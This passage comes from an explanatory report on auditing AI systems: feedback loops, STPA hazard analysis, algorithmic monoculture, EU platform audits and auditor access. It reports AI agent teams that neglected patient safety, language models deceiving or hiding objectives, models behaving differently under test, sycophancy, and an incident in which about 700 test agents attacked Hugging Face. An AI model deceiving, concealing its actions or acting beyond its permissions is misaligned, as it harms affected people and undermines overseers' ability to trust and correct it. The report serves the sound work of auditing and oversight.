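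Suppose that raising today's prediction by 1 raises tomorrow's by 0.05. The standard error of the estimated effect is roughly

*s* ÷ (*σ*√*n*)

where *s* is the natural variation in tomorrow's predictions, *σ* is the standard deviation of the added noise, and *n* is the number of predictions. If *s* is 0.5, *σ* is 0.1 and *n* is 100,000, the standard error is about 0.016, small enough to detect the effect. With half as much noise, the auditor would need four times as many predictions for the same precision.

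Wager and colleagues tested the method on records from a classifier in a live search engine. They added simulated feedback to the records, and the method recovered its approximate shape. *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) points out that more noise makes feedback easier to measure but makes the live predictions worse. This may be acceptable for search results, but noise in a bail score could keep someone in jail.

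All of these methods depend on good records. Besides the logs it keeps for monitoring, an organisation could mark which training data the system influenced and which decisions were random. To apply the correction by Ensign and colleagues, police would also need to record whether patrols discovered an incident or residents reported it. These records take staff time to keep, and because they contain sensitive information, organisations have to restrict access and decide how long to keep them.

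Auditors can compare successive versions of a model by running each one on the same set of cases. If the gap between groups grows, the change must come from the model, because the cases are the same. To distinguish a feedback loop from drift, auditors can train another version without the data that the system influenced and see whether the gap shrinks. They also need outcomes from an independent source, such as hospital records. These comparisons require the organisation to keep old models and people's records for longer. If auditors wait for several retrainings, people may suffer harm in the meantime.

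### Recommender systems

Recommender systems learn from choices they helped shape. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated online shopping and found that this feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied but concentrated total sales on fewer products.

In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), the same group simulated two years of Amazon shopping and Last.fm music listening, with eight recommenders that retrained monthly. At the end, simulated music listeners had more varied histories if they followed recommendations more often. But individual variety fell steadily over the course of the simulations. They conclude that the increase in variety was an illusion.

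That conclusion seems too strong. Variety fell however often the simulated users followed recommendations, even if they never did, so recommendations can't be the only cause. The users' own choices favoured popular and familiar items, which could have narrowed their habits anyway. An auditor therefore needs both a record over time and a comparison with people who don't follow recommendations.

The evidence that sales became concentrated is clearer because it compares sales when nobody follows recommendations with sales when everyone does. The researchers measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all products sell equally and close to 1 if a few products account for nearly all sales. With one recommender on the Amazon data, the coefficient was 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations and 0.95 when everyone did.

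Experiments with real users have had mixed results. Barlacchi and colleagues cite some in which recommendations broadened individual choices and others in which they reduced the variety of what people listened to. One large experiment found no short-term effect on political attitudes. These studies observe real behaviour, but usually over short periods, so they may miss feedback loops that develop slowly.

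### Models trained on model output

Developers train generative models on data from the web, which can include text and images produced by earlier models. The resulting loss of quality is called model collapse, and rare content is especially likely to disappear. Suppose one in 1,000 training examples is in a rare dialect, and each new model learns only from 1,000 examples generated by the previous one. Even if the models reproduce frequencies perfectly, there is a 37% chance that the next training set contains no examples of the dialect. The dialect then can't return unless someone adds real data.

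*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that model collapse is inevitable if models train only on synthetic data, but that accumulating real data can reduce it. Researchers disagree about how much real data is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites proofs that training stays stable if the first model is accurate and the share of real data remains high, but it also cites a result in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed.

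Some researchers use "model collapse" to mean that a model eventually becomes useless. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses a definition that is easier to test, under which a model has collapsed if its error is much larger than it would have been after training on the same amount of natural data.

These findings come from theory and controlled experiments, so they don't show how much the loop has affected models in public use. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that many of the catastrophic scenarios rely on unrealistic training set-ups. As precautions, it describes adding watermarks to generated content and using detectors to give suspected machine-written text less weight in training. Watermarks don't help with output from models whose developers don't add them, and a detector that misclassifies unusual human writing as machine text could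 remove some of the rare content it was meant to protect.

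## Hazards that arise from how parts interact

NASA's Mars Polar Lander crashed although none of its parts had failed. When its legs unfolded during the descent, sensors on them picked up the vibration and sent a brief signal, as engineers would have expected. The software was designed to shut down the engines after a landing. It treated the signal as a touchdown and shut them down while the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes this and several other accidents in which each component did its job but the combination was unsafe.

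Similarly, a county's child-protection hotline may send nobody to a child in danger because of how the scoring model and the screener work together, even when the model passes its accuracy test and the screener follows the rules. An FMEA can easily miss this kind of hazard because it examines a system part by part.

### Four steps, applied to a hotline

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find such hazards. The method treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which can be a person, an organisation or a program, acts on something and receives feedback about it. It also relies on an internal model of the current situation, which can be wrong. The lander's software, for instance, wrongly registered the spacecraft as being on the ground.

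The example below applies STPA to a hotline like Allegheny's. Its details are illustrations, not findings about the county.

Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent. For the hotline, these include a child's injury or death, the needless break-up of a family, and families' loss of trust in public services. The analysts then describe the hazards, which are conditions that could lead to those losses, such as a child in danger getting no visit or a safe family coming under investigation.

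Next they draw a diagram of who controls what:

| Controller | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|
| County managers | The screening rules and the choice of model | Monthly totals and complaints |
| Supervisor | The screener's decisions | The screener's notes and the score |
| Screener | Whether to recommend a visit | The call, county records and the score |
| Scoring model | The default decision when a score is high | County records |

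The model belongs in the table because a high score leads to an investigation by default. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, point out that an AI tool can be an aid in one workplace and a controller in another where staff have to follow its output.

In the third step, the analysts look for unsafe control actions. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Introduction*, lists four ways in which an action can be unsafe:

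| Type | Example from the hotline |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes an action that safety requires | The screener turns away a report about a child in danger |
| Someone takes an action that causes harm | The supervisor approves an investigation of a safe family |
| The action comes too early or too late | The screener decides before recent records reach the database |
| The action stops too soon or goes on too long | Managers keep an old cut-off after a new model has changed what the scores mean |

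Finally, the analysts trace the causes of each unsafe action. Suppose a screener turns away a report about a newborn in danger. The county has few records about the family, so the model gives a score of 3 out of 20. The screener takes the low score as a sign of safety, but it mostly reflects the lack of records. The supervisor sees the same score and agrees. Nobody tells either of them what happens to the child, so they make the same mistake with the next newborn.

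The model may be as accurate as its developers promised, and the supervisor may have reviewed every decision. The analysts would therefore look for remedies in how the parts interact. The screen could show how many records a score is based on, the supervisor could judge some cases before seeing the score, and the county could send later outcomes back to screeners. The analysts then repeat the process with the new design, because a remedy can create new hazards. For example, if a warning about missing records appeared on half of all reports, screeners would probably start to ignore it.

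### What STPA has found in AI systems

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied the method to three systems: an alert for sepsis in premature babies, an automated insulin pump and image generators for artists. The sepsis alert, under development in the Netherlands, predicts a dangerous infection before doctors suspect one. The analysis found that a clinician could misdiagnose a baby after trusting a wrong alert too much or misunderstanding a correct one. Rismani and colleagues note that an audit of the model's accuracy or fairness could find nothing wrong, because this hazard depends on the clinician as well as the model. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* describes a similar use of STPA to look for over-reliance on diagnostic software and misreadings of its output.

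Analysts predicted these hazards rather than observing them in accidents. In *Beyond the ML Model*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023) compared STPA directly with another method, FMEA, by applying both to an image generator. They covered how training data was prepared, how the model was combined with safety filters, and how a filmmaker used it. With both methods, they found that a filter meant to remove foreign words might also remove new English ones, which often come from marginalised groups. With STPA, they also identified problems between teams. The staff responsible for ethics might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late, and the product team might never see how the filter on finished images was performing.

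Each method produced 47 entries across the three stages, so STPA's advantage was in the kind of problem it found. However, neither list was meant to be complete, and the same researcher led both analyses, so ideas from one could have influenced the other.

Leveson and Thomas make the stronger claim that in many comparisons, STPA found every accident scenario that older methods found, as well as others, and took less time and money. But Leveson invented the method, and their handbook doesn't give the details of those comparisons. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) instead calls STPA labour-intensive and notes that its main users are safety-critical industries such as aviation. Both descriptions could be right, since a method that takes little work by the standards of aircraft design may be a lot of work for a software team that now does no hazard analysis. In the image-generator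 study, one analysis of one stage took 10 to 12 hours. Thomas estimates that proper training takes about 40 hours.

The results also depend on who draws the diagram, since an analyst who leaves out the supervisor will find no hazards that involve the supervisor. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis and compare the hazards they find. Standard STPA offers little help with faults inside a model. In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) extended the diagram to cover the collection of training data and the layers of a neural network, and tried the result on an automatic emergency brake.

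### Rare failures in large numbers

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a hazard is, and a team with a long list may be tempted to drop the entries that seem very unlikely. That can be a mistake if the system makes many decisions. Suppose a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring in each decision, and the decisions are independent. The chance of at least one failure in a million decisions is

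1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

After three million decisions, it is 95%. A large platform could make that many in a day.

Ordinary testing can't rule out very rare failures. An auditor who runs 1,000 independent test cases and sees no failure can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. That would still allow 3,000 failures in a million decisions. To show that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million cases without a failure. When a failure would be catastrophic, it is therefore usually more practical to redesign the system so that the failure can't do much damage.

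The 63% figure assumes that decisions fail independently. Suppose instead that the system processes decisions in batches of 1,000, and that a fault always ruins the whole batch. If each batch has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, so does each decision, as before. But a million decisions now make up only 1,000 batches, so the chance of any failure is about 0.1%, and a failure harms 1,000 people at once. The average is still one failed decision per million, but the organisation would need to prepare for very different events.

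Dependence between safeguards also weakens them. If a screener and a supervisor each miss one dangerous case in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will miss about one in a million. If both rely on the same score, they could miss the same cases, as many as one in 1,000, which is about the rate with only one reviewer.

Leveson and Thomas give an example from aviation. A manufacturer had calculated that a cell in its lithium-ion aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a smoke-removal system, but the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered that system. Multiplying the chance of a battery fault by the chance of a smoke-removal fault would have badly underestimated the danger.

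### When many organisations use one model

Separate organisations can make dependent errors too. Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, and each uses a screening tool that wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If the tools' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in 10 million. If all ten employers use the same tool and it gives the same answer each time, the chance is 20%.

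A good applicant receives two wrongful rejections on average, whether the employers share a single tool or use separate ones. An audit of any one employer would find the same error rate either way. But when the employers share a tool, one good applicant in five gets no interviews, while the other four get through every time.

Researchers call the use of one algorithm throughout a field "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with farms that plant a single crop. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), this happens partly because few organisations can afford to build their own systems. Tools with different names may also share a component, such as the same pre-trained language model.

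*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) proposes a measure of systemic failure, which it defines as a case in which a person gets the wrong result from every system they encounter. The measure divides the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that would occur if the systems' errors were independent. For example, if two tools each wrongly reject 20% of good applicants and their errors are independent, both would reject the same 4%. If they actually reject the same 10%, the ratio is 2.5.

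An auditor can't calculate how often several systems fail the same person from each system's error rate alone. Gender Shades found that products from Microsoft, Face++ and IBM misclassified 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women, respectively. If their errors had been independent, all three would have misclassified about 2.5% of these women. If the errors had overlapped as much as possible, the figure would have been 20.8%. To find the actual figure, an auditor has to test every system on the same people and compare the results person by person.

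*Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes the measurements in the 2022 paper as supporting the idea that shared components make systems fail the same people. However, the ratio of observed to expected systemic failures can look alarming even when few people are affected. If two tools each wrongly reject 1% of people, independent errors would coincide for one person in 10,000. An observed rate of one in 1,000 would give a ratio of 10, although far fewer people are affected than in the example with a ratio of 2.5. An auditor should therefore report the rate of systemic failure beside the ratio.

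A shared tool can also make decisions worse for the employers. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, prove that this can happen even if the tool is more accurate than each employer's own method. In a simplified example, two firms choose from the same large pool, which contains one outstanding applicant, and a coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm's own staff spot the applicant 60% of the time, independently of the other firm. An algorithm does so 80% of the time, but if it misses the applicant for one firm, it also misses them for the other.

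| Method | First firm's chance of hiring the applicant | Second firm's chance | Chance that either does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own staff | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Only the first uses the algorithm | 56% | 36% | 92% |
| Both use the algorithm | 40% | 40% | 80% |

The labels "first" and "second" don't indicate order, since either firm may choose first. Starting from the top row, one firm can improve its chances from 42% to 56% by adopting the algorithm. The other can then raise its chances from 36% to 40% by adopting it too. Both end up slightly worse off than when they started, because using the same algorithm a second time adds no information.

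Researchers still dispute how much monoculture harms applicants. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) doubt that monoculture makes systemic exclusion more likely, and find that considerations of people's agency count both for and against it. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 proof, which concerns the quality of decisions, not exclusion. The dispute is partly about what to compare monoculture with. Ten human recruiters don't make independent errors either, because they may share prejudices, so the one-in-10-million figure is too favourable to the alternative.

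If an auditor finds many systemic failures, fixing them need not reduce accuracy. For many tasks, developers can build several models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals. If employers used different models from such a set, a person misjudged by one model would have a better chance with another.

### Audits of systems as a whole

In aviation, specialised audits have checked how components fit together since the 1960s. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, looked for an equivalent in AI. They screened 4,259 documents on AI audits and found 58 that examined how a system's parts connect with each other or with their surroundings. They sorted the connections into three types:

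| Type of integration | What connects | Example of a question for the hotline |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-component | Parts of one AI system | Do live database queries deliver the same records that the developers used in testing? |
| System-environment | An AI system and the people and institutions around it | Do screeners understand what a low score means? |
| Multi-system | Two or more AI systems | If a language model summarises the call, do its omissions affect the score? |

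A check of the first type could have caught Allegheny's false zeros. The 58 documents include two studies of child welfare tools. One is the ACLU's audit of the Allegheny tool, and the other examined how social workers adjusted or kept their own risk scores after seeing an algorithm's.

Most of this work is still at the planning stage, and about two thirds of the documents propose or discuss a method without applying an existing one. The audits assess 33 qualities in total, most often technical performance, and few assess qualities specific to integration. Only 10% check whether connected parts are compatible, 9% whether a process has all the pieces it needs, and 7% whether someone has clear authority over decisions. Some audits measure only a model's accuracy but present the result as a finding about the whole system.

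Davis and colleagues compare the audits with aviation's, which require independent auditors and a recognised standard. Fewer than 5% of the AI documents refer to an established standard, and more than half do not specify who the auditor is. In many cases, the people who built the system helped audit it. Audits of connections between AI systems were especially weak, and usually examined the supplier's model and the customer's application separately. Such an audit can miss a problem that appears only when the two interact.

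Davis and colleagues searched the databases in November 2024, so their review leaves out most of the recent work on AI agents. It also describes what audits are meant to examine, without testing whether they prevent harm. Requiring integration audits does not guarantee that they will be done well. In aviation, two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing had changed the flight-control software without adequate review, and pilots lacked training in how to respond to its errors.

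### Teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents raise the same problem in a new form, because developers usually test a model's safety one agent at a time. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to single agents and to teams that ran on the same model. In each team, a manager divided the work into eight modules, and eight coders wrote one module each and could not message one another.

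One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000, and discharging one cost $500. No program could meet both goals on the test set of 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis, because catching 95% of cases required treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to at least $1,445. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up to save money.

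Programs built by teams of agents caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than programs built by single agents. The gap was 59 percentage points for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, about 35 points for two other recent models, 5 for Claude Opus 4.1 and 1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The ranking reversed on a second task, which was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation but still attracted millions of views. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a single agent, or the same team on a different task, therefore can't predict how a team will behave.

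Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. They had a language model read the transcripts and note whether any agent tested the complete sepsis program, noticed that it would harm patients and tried to fix it. Teams did these things less often than single agents. Across all five models, the single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more cases than the teams' programs. Among runs with the same pattern of testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was only 4 points.

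This is good evidence, though not proof, that unclear responsibility explains much of the gap on the sepsis task. The comparison is statistical, and the model that labelled the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. On the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models.

In experiments with remedies, Srinivasan and colleagues found that having the coders review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder the safety lead, with permission to change any module, and to have the manager write a safety specification before dividing the work. In STPA's terms, this gives the complete system a controller.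 When every coder was responsible, they also had permission to fix each other's modules, so the difference seems to come from naming one agent to do it.

The study covered only Claude models, and its coding tasks put a safety goal in conflict with a business goal. Teams may do better where the two goals are compatible. In a further test with ten consulting assignments, the gap between teams and single agents was clear for Claude Opus 4.1 but smaller for most of the other models.

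### Large platforms under the Digital Services Act

Some hazards involve millions of users as well as a company's software. Suppose a video platform recommends whatever holds people's attention and pays creators per view. Each feature can work as intended, yet together they may reward people for inventing shocking falsehoods. A test of the recommender alone would not examine the payments.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to look for such "systemic risks". The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. According to the European Ombudsman, these companies must assess the risks of their services every year and take steps to reduce those they find. The assessment must cover illegal content, disinformation, and effects on fundamental rights, elections, gender-based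 violence and the protection of minors.

At least once a year, an independent auditor checks whether the company has met its obligations under the Act. The company does the impact assessment and the auditor judges compliance, so neither task is an evaluation of how the platform has affected its users. Chiara and Galli, in *Normative Considerations on Impact Assessments in EU Digital Policy*, group the systemic risk assessment with the EU's data protection and fundamental rights assessments. They find that all three share weaknesses, including in how organisations measure impacts and involve the people affected.

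In November 2025, companies published a new set of risk assessments and audit reports. The audits covered 21 platforms and 2 search engines, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). Outside groups that read the risk assessments were mostly disappointed:

- ECNL's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), by a European civil-society organisation, identifies five major gaps in the assessments from 2023 to 2025 and concludes that in their current form they are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability.
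- Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration*, which compares two sets of reports, finds no substantive progress in how companies understand and address risks to elections and public debate.
- What To Fix's *De-Risking Social Media Monetisation* (2026) concludes that social media companies again failed to assess the risks of their payment schemes adequately, although they had launched or closed several during the year.

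The last finding suggests that companies may be missing the kind of interaction in the video example. All three groups campaign on these issues, and they judged the published reports, not the platforms' effects. A company could have done more work than it published, but outsiders can't check unpublished work.

EU regulators also use the reports. Their first overview of systemic risks drew on the companies' assessments and audits as well as independent sources, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*. The overview covered mental health, the protection of minors and the effects of generative AI, and described measures such as software that detects emojis used as code for illegal drugs. The board of national regulators adopted a second overview on 1 July 2026, according to *The Digital Services Committee has adopted its second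 annual report* (2026) by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. If the companies overlook an interaction, the regulators may overlook it too, unless independent sources cover it.

DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement* (2025) reports that FTI Consulting, which audited the social media platform X, was more critical than other companies' auditors. Some of its negative findings concerned obligations that the European Commission was already investigating. X then hired a different auditor, BDO. A company can have good reasons to change auditors, but if it can replace one after a critical report, the next has a financial reason to be less critical.

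## What auditors need to see

What even a skilled, independent auditor can conclude depends on what the audited organisation lets them see. For example, an auditor who sees only the scores from a child-protection hotline tool can compare groups of families, but can't tell whether a live database is feeding the tool false zeros.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access. Grey-box access adds some internal information to the inputs and outputs of black-box access, and white-box access opens the whole model. "Outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the model, such as code and training data, and a company can grant it alongside any of the others. The table below divides these further and applies them to a hotline score that uses a neural network:

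| What the auditor sees | A question it can help to answer |
|---|---|
| Final outputs | Does the score rise if only a parent's mental health record changes? |
| Raw scores or probabilities | How close was a family to the cut-off for a default investigation? |
| Activations (the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its answer) | Does the model pick up a family's race from other records? |
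| Code and documents | Does the tool show the highest of the children's scores or an average? |
| Training data | Which families are missing from the records? |
| Logs | Did screeners see the right scores last month? |
| Staff | Why did the team choose to predict removals? |

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. Black-box access lets auditors test the system itself rather than rely on a description of it, and the same tests work however the developers built the system. It also exposes less of the company's confidential information than deeper access does.

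Casper and colleagues accept that such tests are useful but consider them too weak for a rigorous audit. An AI system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so an auditor who finds no failures may have asked the wrong questions. An auditor with only black-box access also can't tell which part of a system produced a result. A harmless answer could come from a safe model or from a filter that blocked the model's harmful answer.

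One example from Casper and colleagues concerns sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box auditor can ask the same questions as a conservative and as a liberal and compare the answers. A white-box auditor can also check whether the model's activations differ between the two users. If nothing in the activations reveals the user's politics, that is stronger evidence that the model won't pander to either side than any number of similar answers. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for reading activations are still imperfect.

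An audited company or model may also behave differently under test than in ordinary use.

### An experiment on access, queries and computing power

The debate about access had mostly ignored how many queries an auditor can make and how much computing power they have. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) replaced the human auditor with a "probe", a neural network they trained to do one audit task. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it got and how many parameters it had (a proxy for computing power). They ran each combination 64 times.

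The first task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Goyal and colleagues built 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, trained the probes on 1,155 of them and tested the probes on 253 others. Each estimate used between 4 and 100 queries.

Using a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. With moderately large probes, making more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10. Seeing more of the model's internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, so the main difficulty is collecting enough of them.

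In the second task, the probe had to detect whether a developer had reported a model's real response to a query. The researchers measured success as the chance that the probe would rate a randomly chosen false report as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.50. Probes given only the model's yes-or-no prediction stayed at about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the layer of activations nearest the output added 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. More queries helped, up to about 100 per model.

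The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. A reply counted as a lie if a model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question that it otherwise got right. The averages, on the same scale as before, were:

| | 100 example conversations | 3,000 example conversations |
|---|---|---|
| No activations | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
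| One layer of activations | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Thirty times as many examples therefore made up for most, but not quite all, of the missing access. Each further layer added 0.01 or less to the score, and making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. The averages hide differences between models. Probes using only the text scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, so a rule about access that suits one model may not suit another.

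More queries can replace deeper access when each output reveals a little of the missing information. In the second task, the prediction alone gave no sign of whether the report was honest, so extra queries could not help.

The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With the most data and full access, they scored 0.99 on the kind used in training but only 0.67 on others. More training examples often made them slightly worse at spotting the other kinds, probably because they had learned features specific to the original kind. An auditor who reported only the 0.99 would greatly exaggerate how well the detector would work on a model that lies for its own reasons.

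There are other reasons not to apply these numbers directly to real audits. The small classifiers had five inputs and learned from invented data. Goyal and colleagues knew every right answer and could see every layer, but a real auditor has neither advantage. Some of their comparisons also use the best of the 64 runs, which nobody could identify without knowing the answers. But a better-designed probe might achieve more with the same resources.

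The results support Casper and colleagues on two of the three tasks, and suggest that for simple comparisons between groups, an auditor should usually ask for more queries before asking for access to the model's internals. The experiment didn't test the value of training data or documents. Goyal and colleagues cite a different experiment, in which researchers gave a language model a hidden objective. A team with the model's weights and training data discovered the objective, but a team that could only query the model did not.

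### What published code can establish

Code is among the things companies most often refuse to show, but the social media platform X has published much of the code for its recommender. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the September 2025 version, which has about 615,000 lines. They started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to the code and data behind it, until they reached either an explanation or something X had not released.

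They could establish some rules completely. For example, the main ranking system drops every post older than 48 hours. They could also see how the treatment of paying users had changed. In 2023, the code multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for their followers and by two for other users. The later code doesn't do this, but still passes the checkmark to the ranking model.

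Nobody can tell from the published code how much the checkmark now matters, because the ranking model is missing. The code also omits the real values of the 30 weights that determine which kinds of engagement the system rewards, and sets them all to zero. Bekavac and Mayer list 13 such gaps, including the missing instructions that Grok, X's language model, uses to label posts as spam or low quality.

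They also found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the current system never reaches. An auditor who didn't check which code was still connected could have reported on mechanisms that X had already abandoned. Even the connected code may differ from what X runs. X's owner said in 2023 that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but this repository has had only two substantial updates since its release. X published a rewritten version elsewhere in January 2026, which Bekavac and Mayer did not examine.

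Google argued to the EU in 2021 that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. The X audit shows why code alone is not enough, but also how it can help auditors follow up on outside tests. If a test finds that paying users get more views, for example, the auditor can use the code to identify which model and settings to ask for. EU law lets approved researchers request such data from large platforms.

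### Why companies refuse access

Companies object to deeper access mainly because it could expose trade secrets, personal data or the model itself. These concerns have some basis. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and someone who stole a model could use it without its safeguards. Goyal and colleagues note that people have extracted training data from models through ordinary queries, so even black-box access carries some risk.

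Casper and colleagues propose three kinds of protection. A company can let auditors run their own analyses on a model through a controlled connection, without letting them copy it. It can have them work on its premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. Or it can rely on contracts and penalties, as businesses do with financial auditors. Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire each other's staff.

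When the data is personal, auditors can write their tests using invented records and have the organisation run them on the real ones. The auditors never see anyone's file, but they have to trust the organisation to run the tests properly. Amsterdam did something similar when it ran journalists' tests on its confidential welfare data.

Some newer tools aim to keep auditors from copying the model and the company from seeing the auditors' questions. Brundage and colleagues describe a trial of one such tool, PySyft, with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. The trial has so far covered only small systems that were not in use.

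These measures leave open who decides what the public learns. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish, out of concern for trade secrets. A company has good reason to remove details that would help a competitor or a hacker, but if it alone decides what counts as secret, it can also remove a finding that is merely embarrassing.

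### Access and independence

The auditors with the most access tend to be the least independent:

| Auditor | Typical access | Main threat to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Staff, documents and unfinished versions | The company employs them and decides what to publish |
| Hired | Whatever the contract allows | The client pays and can choose someone else next time |
| Embedded | In principle, close to an employee's | The company can end the arrangement and may control publication |
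| Fully outside | Public outputs and published documents | Legal threats, though they need no one's approval to publish |

Brundage and colleagues think internal audits depend too much on the company to reassure outsiders on their own. For hired auditors, they want fees that don't depend on the result, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditor and client. They also call for ways to pay auditors that don't rely on the companies they examine, because an auditor following these rules would still hope for repeat business.

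Auditors fully outside a company can face legal threats and bans on collecting data. *The right to audit and power asymmetries in algorithm auditing* (Urman, Smirnov and Lasser, 2023) describes how Meta's threats of legal action put pressure on AlgorithmWatch to end a study of Instagram. US court rulings protect some tests for discrimination, but a company can still sue, and a junior researcher may be unable to afford a defence. Many platforms ban automated data collection by default, even when their staff don't mind researchers doing it, because a blanket ban is easy to write and has no downside for the platform.

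Urman and colleagues argue that access also determines which systems get audited. Anyone can open a social media account to test a platform, but an outsider can't test a county's hotline score with invented families or a government's visa system with invented travellers. Outside audits are therefore rarest for some of the systems that affect people most.

Embedded evaluators work inside a company but for another organisation, an arrangement meant to give them both access and independence. In September 2026, the leaders of several AI companies committed to giving them access like an employee's. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the older practice of testing a finished model shortly before release leaves it too late, because a model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it. Apollo Research tests AI models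 and wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit if companies adopt the arrangement. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore what they find.

More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want evaluators to have full editorial control, to have no other significant business with the company, and to disclose how much access they had. They also want each company to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements.

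OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that chief executive Sam Altman promised in September.

### The outside investigation at OpenAI

An investigation earlier that year shows how much the terms can matter. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI then invited two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to investigate.

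Goyal and colleagues present this investigation as an example of weak oversight. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved, and they had to let OpenAI remove any non-public information from their report. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators' own account, confirms these limits but adds details that complicate that assessment.

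The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had about 1,300, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another. They traced a random sample of 100 messages and concluded that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

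Six of the seven questions closely matched ones that METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI added the seventh. The questions covered what the agents did and why, including whether they concealed their actions. The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its planned fixes, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether it was part of a wider pattern. Their findings therefore can't show whether OpenAI had dealt with the problem.

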